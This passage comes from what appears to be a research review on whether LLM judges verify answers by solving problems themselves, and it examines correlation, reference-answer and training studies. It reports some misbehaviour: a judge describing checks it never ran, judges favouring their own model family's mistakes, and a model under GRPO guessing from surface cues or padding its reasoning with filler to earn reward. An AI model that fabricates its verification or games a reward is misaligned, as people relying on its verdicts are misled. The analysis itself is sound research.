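Their results may favour solve-and-compare less strongly than they appear to, because F1 scores depend partly on how many of the judged answers are correct. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 90.8 on questions it could answer and 35.3 on questions it couldn't. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones has an F1 of 90 if 80% of the answers are correct, but an F1 of 51 if only 20% are, although it is no worse at telling the two apart.

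Lin and colleagues therefore used a partial correlation, which measures the link between two things while holding a third fixed. Let G be 1 if the verifier answers the question correctly itself, J be 1 if its verdict is right, and A be 1 if the answer it marks is correct, with each being 0 otherwise. If r is the ordinary correlation between two of these, the partial correlation between solving and judging is

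r(G,J | A) = (r(G,J) − r(G,A) · r(J,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²))

A value of 0 would mean that, among equally correct answers, solving the question has no linear relationship with judging it well. The main results include 33 values, one for each of the 11 models on each of three sets of questions. Of these, 25 were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that judging is largely independent of answering.

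That conclusion is too strong for the easiest questions. Suppose a verifier fails to solve 4 of 100 questions and gives 10 wrong verdicts. Even if all four failures are among the ten, the ordinary correlation is only 0.61, because the other six wrong verdicts are on questions the verifier solved. Several of the models answered nearly all the grade-school maths questions correctly, so their correlations there depend on a few failures.

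The correlations also aren't lower for subjective questions. They average about 0.21 for grade-school maths, 0.23 for MMLU-Pro and 0.28 for MT-Bench's writing questions, where the correct answers come from human preferences. Under solve-and-compare, the correlation should be lowest for writing. But predicting what people prefer is already a form of judging, so the writing figure may only show that a model's two judgements tend to agree.

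Finally, Lin and colleagues put the verifier's own earlier answer into the prompt as a reference. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 values exceeded 0.5. A verifier that relies on its own answer also repeats any mistakes in it, so the higher correlation doesn't mean that the verdicts became more accurate. On MMLU-Pro, the method beat ordinary reasoning only for models that could answer more than about half of the questions.

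*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) reports a much larger but less reliable effect. GPT-4 and GPT-5 had to find the first wrong step in a solution, or report that there was none. They were 34 to 46 points more accurate on problems they had solved. However, this comparison doesn't control for whether the solution being judged was correct, and both models did far better on correct solutions than on faulty ones. GPT-5 also reportedly solved only 30.5% of the MATH problems and found the first error in only 5% to 7% of faulty solutions, which is implausibly low for such a strong model. Some of the failures to find the first error may just be numbering errors, because the labels count steps from zero. In one example, GPT-4 described the same mistake as the human annotator but placed it in step 3 instead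 of step 2.

### How difficulty changes the link

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied how the link between solving a problem and judging it depends on the problem's difficulty. They had 15 models answer about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and then check one another's answers. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. To score the verifiers, they averaged the share of correct answers accepted and the share of incorrect answers rejected, so a verifier that guesses at random or accepts every answer scores about 50%.

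Across all problems, the models that solved more were also better verifiers. But the correlation was strong (above 0.9) only for problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time. On hard problems, better solvers were barely better verifiers. On easy problems, verification improved steadily with solving ability, then steeply once a model solved about 90% of them.

The hard maths problems help test whether a verifier only solves the problem and compares answers. Such a verifier would judge every answer correctly on problems it solves. On the others, its wrong answer would rarely match the answer it was checking, so it would reject almost everything and score about 50%. Its overall score would again be (1 + s)/2, where s is the share of problems it solves. In one band of hard problems, Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% and Qwen3-32B about 60%, which would give scores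 of about 70% and 80%. Both scored about 70%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that verification improves only after a model passes some threshold of solving ability, but Qwen3-32B may also not have used all of its ability when checking.

At the other extreme, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve almost all the easiest maths problems, yet their scores as verifiers differed by about ten points. So knowing the answer to a problem evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will judge someone else's solution correctly.

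Zhou and colleagues also examined what verifiers write. One problem was to find the probability that two bags of coloured balls have the same contents after two people swap balls at random. The correct answer is 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct response for disagreeing with it. To see how common this is, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check GPT-4o's reasoning for cases where it had produced its own solution or claim and made a mistake in it. GPT-4.1-mini found such mistakes in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem.

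This is the most direct evidence here that verifiers solve problems as they check them. But solve-and-compare may account for fewer than 39% of the rejections, because the prompt for GPT-4.1-mini counted any incorrect mathematical or logical claim as a mistake, not only a wrong final answer. The paper also doesn't report how often the same mistakes appear when GPT-4o accepts a correct answer. If they were almost as common there, they would explain little about why it rejects other correct answers.

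Some verifiers did worse than guessing on hard logic questions, and solve-and-compare could explain why. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always chooses a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer. It also accepts an incorrect answer half the time, when that answer matches its own choice, so its score would be 25%. With ten options, it would reject eight of the nine incorrect answers and score 44%, which is much closer to the 50% expected from guessing. Zhou and colleagues saw scores below 50% on the logic questions, which often have three or four options, but not on the ten-option knowledge questions.

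Debatable answers could produce the same pattern, though. In one of the hard logic questions, the premise is that platypuses are mammals, and the task is to decide whether it follows that they are reptiles. The official answer is "uncertain", because nothing in the question rules out a mammal being a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B judged the correct answer to be "no" and rejected a response that said "uncertain". Many people would also answer "no". Questions like this end up among the hardest because models keep giving an answer that the benchmark counts as wrong.

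Reasoning also changed how verifiers treated incorrect answers. A verifier that solves the problem itself should reject incorrect answers more often on easier problems. The ordinary models showed no such trend, but two Qwen3 models in thinking mode did. Together with the gaps on GPQA, this suggests that long reasoning makes a judge behave more like a solver, though both results come from small sets of related models.

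### When a convincing answer outweighs a correct one

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that judges often favoured the stronger model's answer even when it was wrong. If a judge solves the problem itself, its verdict shouldn't depend on which model wrote the answer. The judges saw pairs of answers to maths problems and had to say whether both, one or neither was correct. When only the much weaker model's answer was correct, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%, whereas when only the much stronger model's answer was correct, one judge, Llama 3.1 70B, sometimes had an accuracy close to 100%.

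In this early study, the models' scores at solving problems explained 85% to 93% of the variation in judging accuracy, but this is weaker evidence for solve-and-compare than it seems. Stephan and colleagues fitted a separate equation for each judge. Within one equation, the judge's own solving score changes only between the three datasets, so much of the variation must come from the models whose answers it judged. Pairs from strong models are easier to judge because both answers are often correct, and judges recognise that case more than 95% of the time.

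Simple features of the text, such as word choice and sequences of parts of speech, predicted 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts. This doesn't prove that the judges relied on style, since correct answers may also use different words from incorrect ones. Having the judge solve the problem itself, then taking a majority vote among its answer and the two it was judging, usually worked better than letting it choose between those two. This result is more telling, because it means that at least some judges were better at solving these problems than at using that ability to judge.

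Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect while keeping the problems the same. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect maths answers written by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. The weaker model's answers more often contradicted themselves or contained basic arithmetic mistakes. If Qwen2.5-72B had solved each problem itself and compared results, incorrect answers without such obvious errors should have been about as easy to reject as those with them. This might not hold if strong models tend to make the same mistakes, because Qwen2.5-72B could then reach the same wrong answer as Qwen3-32B.

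There is some evidence for that exception. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 21 models as verifiers on nine benchmarks. Better solvers were more accurate verifiers overall, but they were also more likely to accept incorrect answers from themselves or from models in the same family, though not from other families. Similarly, on JudgeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on the usual pairs but 44.8% on pairs that Tan and colleagues built from Claude's own answers. GPT-4o did only slightly worse on Claude's pairs than on the usual ones, so general difficulty can't explain most of Claude's drop.

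A judge would behave this way if it solved each problem and repeated its earlier mistake, or if it preferred reasoning similar to its own. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether a judge also favours answers from its own model family when they contain mistakes it doesn't make when solving the problem itself.

### Why the link is strong across models but weak across problems

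In the data from Sun and colleagues, the correlation between average solving accuracy and average judging accuracy across their 12 models is 0.90. But for Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU-Pro, the correlation between solving a particular problem and judging it correctly is only about 0.17. Neither correlation is in the paper, although both can be calculated from its published figures.

Across models, skill at solving problems would correlate with skill at judging answers even if judging never involved solving, because larger and better-trained models tend to be better at most tasks. Similarly, students who do well in algebra often do well in history without using algebra to write their essays. Averaging each model's results over hundreds of problems also removes most of the luck in individual verdicts, which makes the pattern across models look very regular.

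The best solver is not always the best judge. In the experiments by Stephan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B was the best solver, but the smaller Qwen2.5-14B was the better judge on all three datasets. When exactly one of two answers to a MATH problem was correct, the smaller model gave the right verdict 80% of the time and the larger one 70%.

For a single model, the correlation across problems between solving a problem and judging it correctly can be weak even if the model reaches every verdict by solving the problem. If a judge has a 50% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, and always judges by solving the problem again, its first result won't predict whether it succeeds while judging, so the correlation will be zero. JudgeBench probably contains many problems that GPT-4o solves only some of the time, since every pair comes from a question GPT-4o answered inconsistently.

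This may partly explain why the correlation rose when Lin and colleagues showed verifiers their own earlier answers. The verifier no longer had to solve the problem a second time, so it couldn't reach a different answer. But the correlation would also rise if the verifier hadn't been solving the problem at all and started relying on the answer in its prompt, so the rise alone doesn't show which happened.

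Researchers could test this better by recording the answer that the judge reaches *while judging*, checking whether it is correct, and seeing whether the verdict follows from it. They could also give the judge many attempts at each problem, then measure the reasoning gain separately for problems it usually solves and problems it almost never solves. If solve-and-compare is right, nearly all of the gain should come from the first group. The studies above can't show whether it does, because they mostly let the judges reason throughout and so didn't measure accuracy without reasoning.

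## Experiments that give judges reference answers or other people's reasoning

An experiment can test cause more directly than these correlations can, by changing one part of what the judge reads while keeping the model, question and response the same. If supplying the correct answer greatly improves the verdicts, the judge probably lacked an answer to compare the response with.

### Reference answers for questions the judge can and can't answer

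Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested reference answers on the ten maths questions described earlier. Telling GPT-4 to solve each question first had cut the number of wrong answers it accepted from 14 to 6 in 20 trials, but it still copied mistakes from the responses in view. The researchers then had GPT-4 answer each question in a separate prompt and showed it that answer while it judged, which reduced the number to 3. The difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance, but the drop from 14 to 3 is harder to explain that way. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers itself, so they contained nothing it couldn't produce without help.

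A reference written by a model can be wrong, though. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the GPT-4 references that MT-Bench supplies for its 40 maths and reasoning questions and found 15 of them incorrect or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference uses the right formula but turns a −3 into a +3 and gives the area as 0. The correct area is 3, so a judge that relied on this reference would reject a correct response.

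To find out how much this matters, Krumdick and colleagues collected 1,200 responses from six models to these 40 questions and 160 new ones about business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each response, with a human-written solution to refer to. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases where the analysts reached no consensus or agreed only that they weren't sure. This left 1,036 responses for judges to mark one at a time, and 604 pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. Five of the six models then served as judges. Each reasoned before every verdict, and the majority verdict from five attempts counted.

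The table gives each judge's agreement with the analysts on the pairs, measured by kappa. The three figures in each cell are for judging with no reference, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference.

| Judge | Questions the judge answered correctly | Questions the judge got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.28 / 0.14 / 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 / 0.74 / 0.91 | 0.27 / 0.19 / 0.80 |
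| Phi-4 | 0.60 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.22 / 0.13 / 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 / 0.45 / 0.65 | 0.10 / 0.08 / 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.12 / 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.16 / 0.09 / 0.52 |

On questions the judges got wrong, human reference answers helped a great deal. Using a judge's own answer as the reference slightly lowered agreement for all five judges, although the margins of error are wide. Some of the response pairs also included the judge's own wrong response, which would have closely matched its reference.

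More surprisingly, reference answers helped on questions the judges had already answered correctly. GPT-4o could reason before its verdict in every condition, yet its kappa rose from 0.51 to 0.78 when the researchers showed it its own correct answer. That reference should have made little difference if GPT-4o had already been solving each problem and comparing answers. Perhaps it failed to solve some problems a second time, or the responses misled it, as they misled GPT-4 in the earlier test. Either way, the judges did not make full use of what they could solve, even with room to reason. They don't seem to solve and compare reliably on their own, although the method works well when someone else arranges it.

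The most important property of a reference is its correctness. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, human references gave a kappa of 0.69 and GPT-4o's human-verified answers gave 0.61, a difference that isn't statistically significant. A reference from an unrelated question gave 0.50, close to the 0.46 with no reference, so extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement. A subtly wrong reference lowered kappa to 0.21, mainly because judges rejected correct responses that disagreed with it.

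Krumdick and colleagues also report that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong judge with references it wrote itself. This held for marking single responses, where Qwen2.5 7B with human references scored 0.63 and GPT-4o with its own scored 0.52, but not for pairs, where Qwen scored 0.56 and GPT-4o scored 0.64. Qwen often failed to tell which response agreed with the correct answer, even with that answer in its prompt.

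When the researchers replaced the judge with software that picks the response more similar to the reference, the best method reached a kappa of 0.38 on the pairs, against 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B with the same references. Comparing a response with a reference is therefore a separate skill from solving the problem. Some of the benefit of reasoning could come from better comparison, even when the judge doesn't need to solve anything.

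The study probably exaggerates the value of human references, because the analysts marked responses using the same solutions that the judges later received. A debatable detail in a solution would push the analysts and the judge towards the same verdict. Some of the questions are debatable. In the labels released with *No Free Labels*, one analyst marked a GPT-4o answer in a conversation about pension plans as correct, while the other two weren't sure. But the shared solutions can't explain the whole pattern, since human references helped much more on questions that the judges had got wrong.

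### References that contradict what the judge has learned

If a judge compares responses with its own answer, that answer might influence the verdict even when the prompt supplies a different one. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with factual questions from four datasets. They replaced each correct reference with a wrong one and told 13 judges to grade answers against the reference provided. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they changed the reference from "Shere Khan" to "Bing Russell". A judge that follows the instruction should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

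In what the researchers call a random swap, the wrong reference is an answer to some other question, so it is often absurd. The table shows how often judges gave the required verdict after a random swap on two of the datasets, NQ-Open (general questions) and SciQ (school science questions).

| Judge | Accepts the answer that matches the wrong reference (NQ-Open / SciQ) | Rejects the true answer (NQ-Open / SciQ) |
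|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% / 14% | 92% / 86% |
| Qwen3 4B, non-thinking | 54% / 18% | 95% / 91% |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking | 96% / 93% | 71% / 24% |
| Qwen3 30B, non-thinking | 51% / 15% | 89% / 84% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 98% / 94% | 84% / 75% |
| GPT-5 | 99% / 99% | 93% / 92% |

GPT-4o rejected 73% of the answers that matched the swapped reference on NQ-Open and 86% on SciQ. Lee and colleagues conclude that judges disregard the reference and rely on what they already know. This is only partly right, because a judge that relied entirely on its own knowledge would accept the true answer, and the second column shows that GPT-4o usually rejected that too. It seems to have required an answer to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge, which no answer could do after a swap.

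The judge's own knowledge appears to cause the problem. Replacing the original reference with a judge's own wrong answer barely changed that judge's accuracy. Judges also followed the reference more readily on facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, subtly wrong references misled the judges, while absurd ones often failed to mislead GPT-4o. When the wrong reference was plausible, such as the name of a different goalkeeper, GPT-4o accepted the answer that matched it 71% of the time on NQ-Open, up from 27%. A judge probably adopts a reference more readily when it has no confident answer of its own or can't detect the error, which would help explain the difference.

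Whether reasoning helps a judge follow the reference depends on the kind of reasoning. Lee and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell when they replaced the correct reference. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made the fall smaller for plausible replacements on all four datasets. For random replacements, it made the fall larger on three of the four, including SciQ, where it grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. A judge that rejected every answer after the swap would still be right half the time, so a 66-point fall means that GPT-4o must have accepted the true answer at least 32% of the time, up from about 15% without step-by-step reasoning. On SciQ, reasoning made GPT-4o rely less on the reference and more on its own knowledge.

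The Qwen3 thinking models, by contrast, accepted nearly every answer that matched the wrong reference, but they also accepted more true answers that contradicted it. The 4B thinking model accepted 76% of the true answers on SciQ, but its overall accuracy was only 58%, against 55% for the non-thinking model. At that size, thinking mostly replaced one kind of error with another. At 30B, accuracy was much higher with thinking, at 85% against 49% without it. At both sizes the thinking and non-thinking judges are separate models, so differences in their training may explain some of these results.

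### Reasoning with and without a reference

The best test of the solve-and-compare explanation would have the same judge mark the same responses under all four combinations of reasoning on or off and a correct reference present or absent. If reasoning helps mainly by supplying an answer, it should help a lot without the reference and almost not at all with it. Krumdick and colleagues varied the reference but always let the judge reason, so they tested only two of the four combinations.

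Lee and colleagues also had their judges grade answers against the original, correct references. When the wrong answers were random, the 30B Qwen3 judge scored 98.6% on SciQ without thinking and 99.0% with it. Solve-and-compare predicts such a small gain, but there was almost no room for a larger one. When the wrong answers were plausible, accuracy rose from 91.7% without thinking to 99.2% with it. The non-thinking judge accepted about one in six plausible wrong answers even though the reference contradicted them, while the thinking judge accepted fewer than one in fifty. The judge didn't have to solve the problem, so thinking must have helped it compare the answers or follow the instruction, unless the difference came from the models' training.

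This counts against the claim that a correct reference removes all the benefit of reasoning. It doesn't show how much of the benefit a reference removes, since every judge in the experiment had a reference. The questions also ask for facts that a model either remembers or doesn't, whereas the largest gains from reasoning are on problems that take several steps to solve.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) varied reference answers, descriptions of what each score means, and step-by-step reasoning, using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges. It found that references and score descriptions were both essential for matching human ratings, while reasoning added little once the judge had detailed criteria. This roughly fits the solve-and-compare explanation, but a detailed description of a good answer can help a judge in ways unrelated to solving the problem.

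The comparison by Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggests the same thing. All their judges had the correct answer. Changing the reasoning effort barely affected accuracy and didn't change how lenient the judges were, although a more detailed prompt made them up to 28.9 points less lenient. But low effort still involves some reasoning, which may be all a judge needs to compare an answer with a reference.

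A full crossed experiment would also have to account for a ceiling effect, because a correct reference raises accuracy so much that reasoning can add only a little more in percentage points. Researchers should therefore compare the share of errors that reasoning removes in each condition, and use wrong answers that are hard to tell apart from the reference.

### Showing the judge how the response was reached

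Researchers can also show the judge the reasoning that led to an answer, instead of a reference answer from outside the response. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten judges mark answers as correct or incorrect, first seeing only the answer and then seeing the answering model's full chain of reasoning. The judges had to give their verdicts directly, without reasoning of their own.

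The effect depended heavily on the judge. The table covers Qwen3 8B's answers to 500 factual questions. Only 23% of those answers were correct. Tu and colleagues report errors as a share of all answers, so the percentages in the table are recalculated as shares of the wrong answers and of the correct ones.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only → with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, answer only → with reasoning |
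|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The weaker judges accepted many more wrong answers once they saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues describe the stronger judges as more selective, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude did accept far fewer wrong answers. In one example, the question was when Toyota first came to the United States. The reasoning mentioned the correct year, 1957, but settled on 1958, and the strong judges rejected the answer.

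But some of that selectiveness is just strictness. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, mainly because it rejected more answers, both correct and wrong, and most of the answers were wrong. When correct and wrong answers are weighted equally, its accuracy fell from about 81% to 74%. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved slightly by the same measure, from 73% to 76%.

The opposite happened on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where 94% of the answers were correct. Seeing the reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, only slightly above the 94% that a judge would score by accepting every answer. Qwen3 8B was now accepting 99% of all answers, including most of the wrong ones.

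Persuasive reasoning swayed strong judges too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, every judge accepted more of them after seeing its reasoning. Tu and colleagues suggest that this reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong.

### Solving afresh or checking the given steps

The phrase "solve and compare" tends to blur the difference between solving a problem independently and checking the response's steps for a mistake. In the triangle example, a judge that solves the problem independently gets 3 and rejects the answer 0 without reading the response's steps. A judge that checks the steps has to notice that −3 became +3 between two lines. Checking can work on problems the judge couldn't solve alone, but a persuasive response could mislead the judge.

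Changing the reasoning steps while keeping the final answer the same can separate the two explanations. If a judge solves the problem afresh, its verdict shouldn't change. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. When the statements came at the beginning, GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of the answers instead of 48.6%, and Qwen3 8B accepted 61.0% instead of 91.0%. Putting them at the end had much less effect. These judges were reacting to the reasoning they were shown, including how well it read.

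Tu and colleagues conclude that factual accuracy matters too, because most judges accepted even fewer answers when the inserted statements were false. GPT-4o was an exception, accepting 23.4% with four false statements at the beginning, more than with four true ones. The interruption seems to have affected its verdicts more than the errors did. None of the judges could reason before the verdict, and they may behave differently when they can.

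The reference experiments separate the two by hiding the responses while the model solves the problem. When GPT-4 could see the responses, it often followed their steps, even when instructed to solve the problem independently. Generating the answer in a separate prompt prevents this, which may be why judges did so much better with their own correct answers as references. This adds little computation because one reference can be reused for every response to the same question.

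### What judges write about their verdicts

Another approach is to classify what judges write. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) did this for judges that decided whether another model's solution was correct, in some cases after reading arguments for and against it. The tasks were programming problems and ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A Claude Opus model read the judges' verdicts and recorded whether each judge had done its own work, such as tracing the code or deriving the rule again, or had only restated what others claimed.

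On the puzzles, both judges did some work of their own in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model and which arguments it had read. On code, Qwen3.5-35B did some work of its own in at least 94% of its correct verdicts. The smaller gpt-oss-20B did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the solution or its author's defence, but in 16% to 31% when it also saw a critic's opinion.

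The judges also accepted wrong solutions for different reasons on puzzles and on code. In 89% to 100% of these errors on puzzles, the judge adopted the solver's proposed rule and checked the solution against that rule instead of the puzzle, so it checked later steps without questioning the first. On code, 92% to 100% of the two weaker judges' errors involved restating claims as though that were a check. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a proposed rule for a puzzle can look like all the evidence a judge needs, whereas with code it is more obvious that some checking remains.

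However, no judge worked on both kinds of task, so the contrast could come from differences between the models rather than the tasks. A single AI reviewer assigned the labels, and no person has checked them. The category for real verification includes both deriving an answer and tracing the given code, so it can't show which of the two the judges were doing.

A more basic problem with reading verdicts this way is that the written reasoning may not be what produced the verdict. In one case, a program failed when its input was 0, and a critic had pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case and printed the right result. The program contained no such special case, but the judge approved it with a stated confidence of 0.99.

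The stronger Qwen3.5-35B made the reverse mistake. It rejected a correct program because of a bug that the code explicitly guarded against, and supported this with two contradictory traces of the same example. These cases show that the checks never took place as described, but not what led to the verdicts. The judge may have reached its verdict first and written the checks to fit, or it may have tried to trace the code and made mistakes.

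The written verdict can also leave out reasoning the judge did. The reviewer counted a verdict of a few words as restating, but a model with hidden reasoning might have solved the problem before writing it. A stronger test would change an intermediate result in the judge's reasoning, let the judge continue from there, and see whether the verdict changes. If the judge has worked out that the answer is 204 and someone edits this to 210, it should now prefer the response that ends in 210 if it really compares answers.

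## Training experiments: does reasoning learned on maths and code carry over to judging?

The experiments so far changed what a judge reads or how much it reasons. Training experiments change what it has learned, so they test the training-transfer explanation more directly. That explanation holds that reasoning learned on checkable problems doesn't help a judge with subjective tasks. This is a weaker claim than saying that no reasoning helps with those tasks, however the judge learned it.

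One convincing case of a judge that learned to reach better subjective verdicts by reasoning would refute the stronger claim but would not affect the weaker one.

### Transfer outside judging

The gap between maths and other tasks predates most thinking models. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared answers with and without a chain of thought for 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large gains mainly in maths and logic. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, a chain of thought made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out symbolic steps, and dedicated solving software did this better than models using a chain of thought.

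These models were answering questions, not judging answers. But the study appeared before DeepSeek-R1, when most models reasoned only when prompted to, so RLVR on maths and code can't be the only cause of the gap. Training more broadly could still be the only cause, since models learn from a great deal of text that works through maths problems step by step and probably much less that explains why one poem is better than another.

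*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models that do well at maths. The tests covered other reasoning tasks, such as coding and planning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. A "Transferability Index" measured how far each model's gains in maths carried over to these tasks. The gains carried over for some models but not for others. The paper doesn't describe any tests of judging.

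### Reasoning about Netflix's guidelines

Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, tested models on four yes-or-no judging tasks from Netflix's recommendation system. The models had to decide whether a user's query broke the company's sensitivity guidelines, whether a generated response complied with them, whether the response's text properly addressed the query, and whether the film or series it offered properly addressed the query. People labelled every item using Netflix's production guidelines.

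The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", which gives a rare answer as much weight as a common one. Random guessing scores at most about 0.5. The paper doesn't name the first two models in the table, which are proprietary.

| Task | General model, no reasoning → explicit reasoning | Reasoning model, low → high effort | Mistral-7B, without → with reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B, without → with reasoning |
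|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query sensitivity | 0.901 → 0.887 | 0.895 → 0.874 | 0.707 → 0.724 | 0.748 → 0.805 |
| Response sensitivity | 0.622 → 0.619 | 0.564 → 0.580 | 0.555 → 0.646 | 0.561 → 0.520 |
| Text quality | 0.892 → 0.876 | 0.882 → 0.863 | 0.402 → 0.465 | 0.458 → 0.512 |
| Title quality | 0.513 → 0.520 | 0.503 → 0.502 | 0.505 → 0.518 | 0.544 → 0.539 |

Reasoning slightly lowered most of the proprietary models' scores. Repeated runs differed by less than 0.01, but the models always chose the most likely next word, so the runs would have been nearly identical anyway. This difference doesn't measure how much the scores depended on which items happened to be in the test. The general model had a larger loss on response sensitivity when it took a majority vote over eight attempts, scoring 0.690 without reasoning and 0.574 with it. On title quality, every model scored so close to chance that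 the changes mean little.

Dong and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5 and the proprietary models apply rigid, mathematical reasoning to human questions, while Mistral, which is weaker at maths, reasons more flexibly and so gains on all four tasks. Comparing two 7B models can't establish this, because they come from different developers and differ in their training data and much else. Mistral also scored lower than Qwen on every task without reasoning, which left it more room to improve. And on query sensitivity, Qwen gained more than three times as much as Mistral, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that skill at maths limits the gains from reasoning. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on maths and another on an equal amount of something else, then compare their reasoning gains on these tasks.

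### When training shortens the reasoning

Dong and colleagues next used GRPO, the group-scoring method behind DeepSeek-R1, to train the two open models on the human labels, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Mistral improved on all four tasks. Qwen's score rose from 0.512 to 0.558 on text quality but fell on the other three tasks. On query sensitivity, for example, it fell from 0.805 to 0.749. Two newer variants of GRPO produced the same pattern.

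Qwen's reasoning also got shorter after about 70 of the 400 training steps. Dong and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and suggest that the model could earn rewards faster by guessing from surface cues than by deliberating. "Collapse" is a strong word for a drop in average length from about 300 tokens to about 170 on query sensitivity.

Surprisingly, training on a task's own labels made Qwen worse at the task, possibly because the reward counted correct verdicts, whereas macro-F1 weights the two answers equally. If most queries are harmless, a model that tends to answer "harmless" could get more reward but a lower macro-F1.

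The researchers tried three ways to keep the reasoning long. Simply rewarding length made Qwen write repetitive nonsense up to the limit of 8,192 tokens, and its score fell to 0.210. Penalising reasoning for falling short of 1,000 tokens produced fluent filler followed by a guess, and a score of 0.760. The third reward paid for length only when the verdict was correct. For reasoning of L tokens, it was

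- 1 + 0.0002 × L for a correct verdict, if L is below 1,000
- 1 for a correct verdict, if L is 1,000 or more
- 0 for a wrong verdict

A correct verdict after 200 tokens therefore earned a reward of 1.04, and one after 900 tokens earned 1.18. Because GRPO compares eight attempts at the same item, training favoured the longer of two correct attempts. Wrong attempts earned nothing extra for length. Qwen's reasoning settled at about 980 tokens, and the model's score on query sensitivity rose to 0.851. On title quality it scored 0.572, compared with 0.544 for the untrained model without reasoning.

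This counts against the claim that no reasoning can help with subjective judgements. Some of the improvement must come from learning the labels, and Dong and colleagues don't report the score of a Qwen trained on the same labels to answer without reasoning. But the other training runs all used the same labels, so they are rough substitutes. On query sensitivity, the run with short reasoning scored 0.749 and the run with filler scored 0.760. If the content of the reasoning made no difference, the third run should have scored about the same.

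The 0.09 gap between the filler reward and the successful one needs replication, because it is surprisingly large for two rewards that differ mainly in how they treat wrong verdicts. The researchers tried the successful reward on only one model and two tasks. Query sensitivity is also a mild test of subjectivity, because the guidelines list examples of what does and doesn't count, and it is easier to reason about how to apply rules than about taste.

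The result only partly fits the weaker claim. Standard reasoning worked poorly for Qwen on response sensitivity, but it raised query sensitivity by 0.057 before any training on the task, so some of what Qwen had learned about reasoning carried over.

Dong and colleagues also had the proprietary general model reason in the voice of 1,500 personas. On one of the sensitivity tasks, scores ranged from 0.416 to 0.792 depending on the persona. They read this as evidence that much of the error comes from the wrong style of reasoning. But a persona has its own opinions as well as a style, so a character who is hard to offend will disagree with the labels however well it reasons. Picking the best of 1,500 personas after seeing the labels also exaggerates what anyone could achieve in practice.

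### Turning a preference into a checkable reward

A program can check whether a judge picked the poem labelled as better, even though it can't check whether a poem is good. Several groups have used this kind of check to train judges with RLVR. The judge earns a reward when its verdict matches the label, so training reinforces whatever reasoning tends to lead to the labelled verdict. The judge also learns the labels' quirks, because the check is only as reliable as the labels.

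In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained judges on 22,000 pairs of responses without human labels. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer. The other 17,000 prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. To make a worse response for these, a model altered the user's instruction and then answered the altered version. The "subjective" part of the training therefore mostly taught the judge to notice when a response answers a slightly different question, which is much more clear-cut than a matter of taste.

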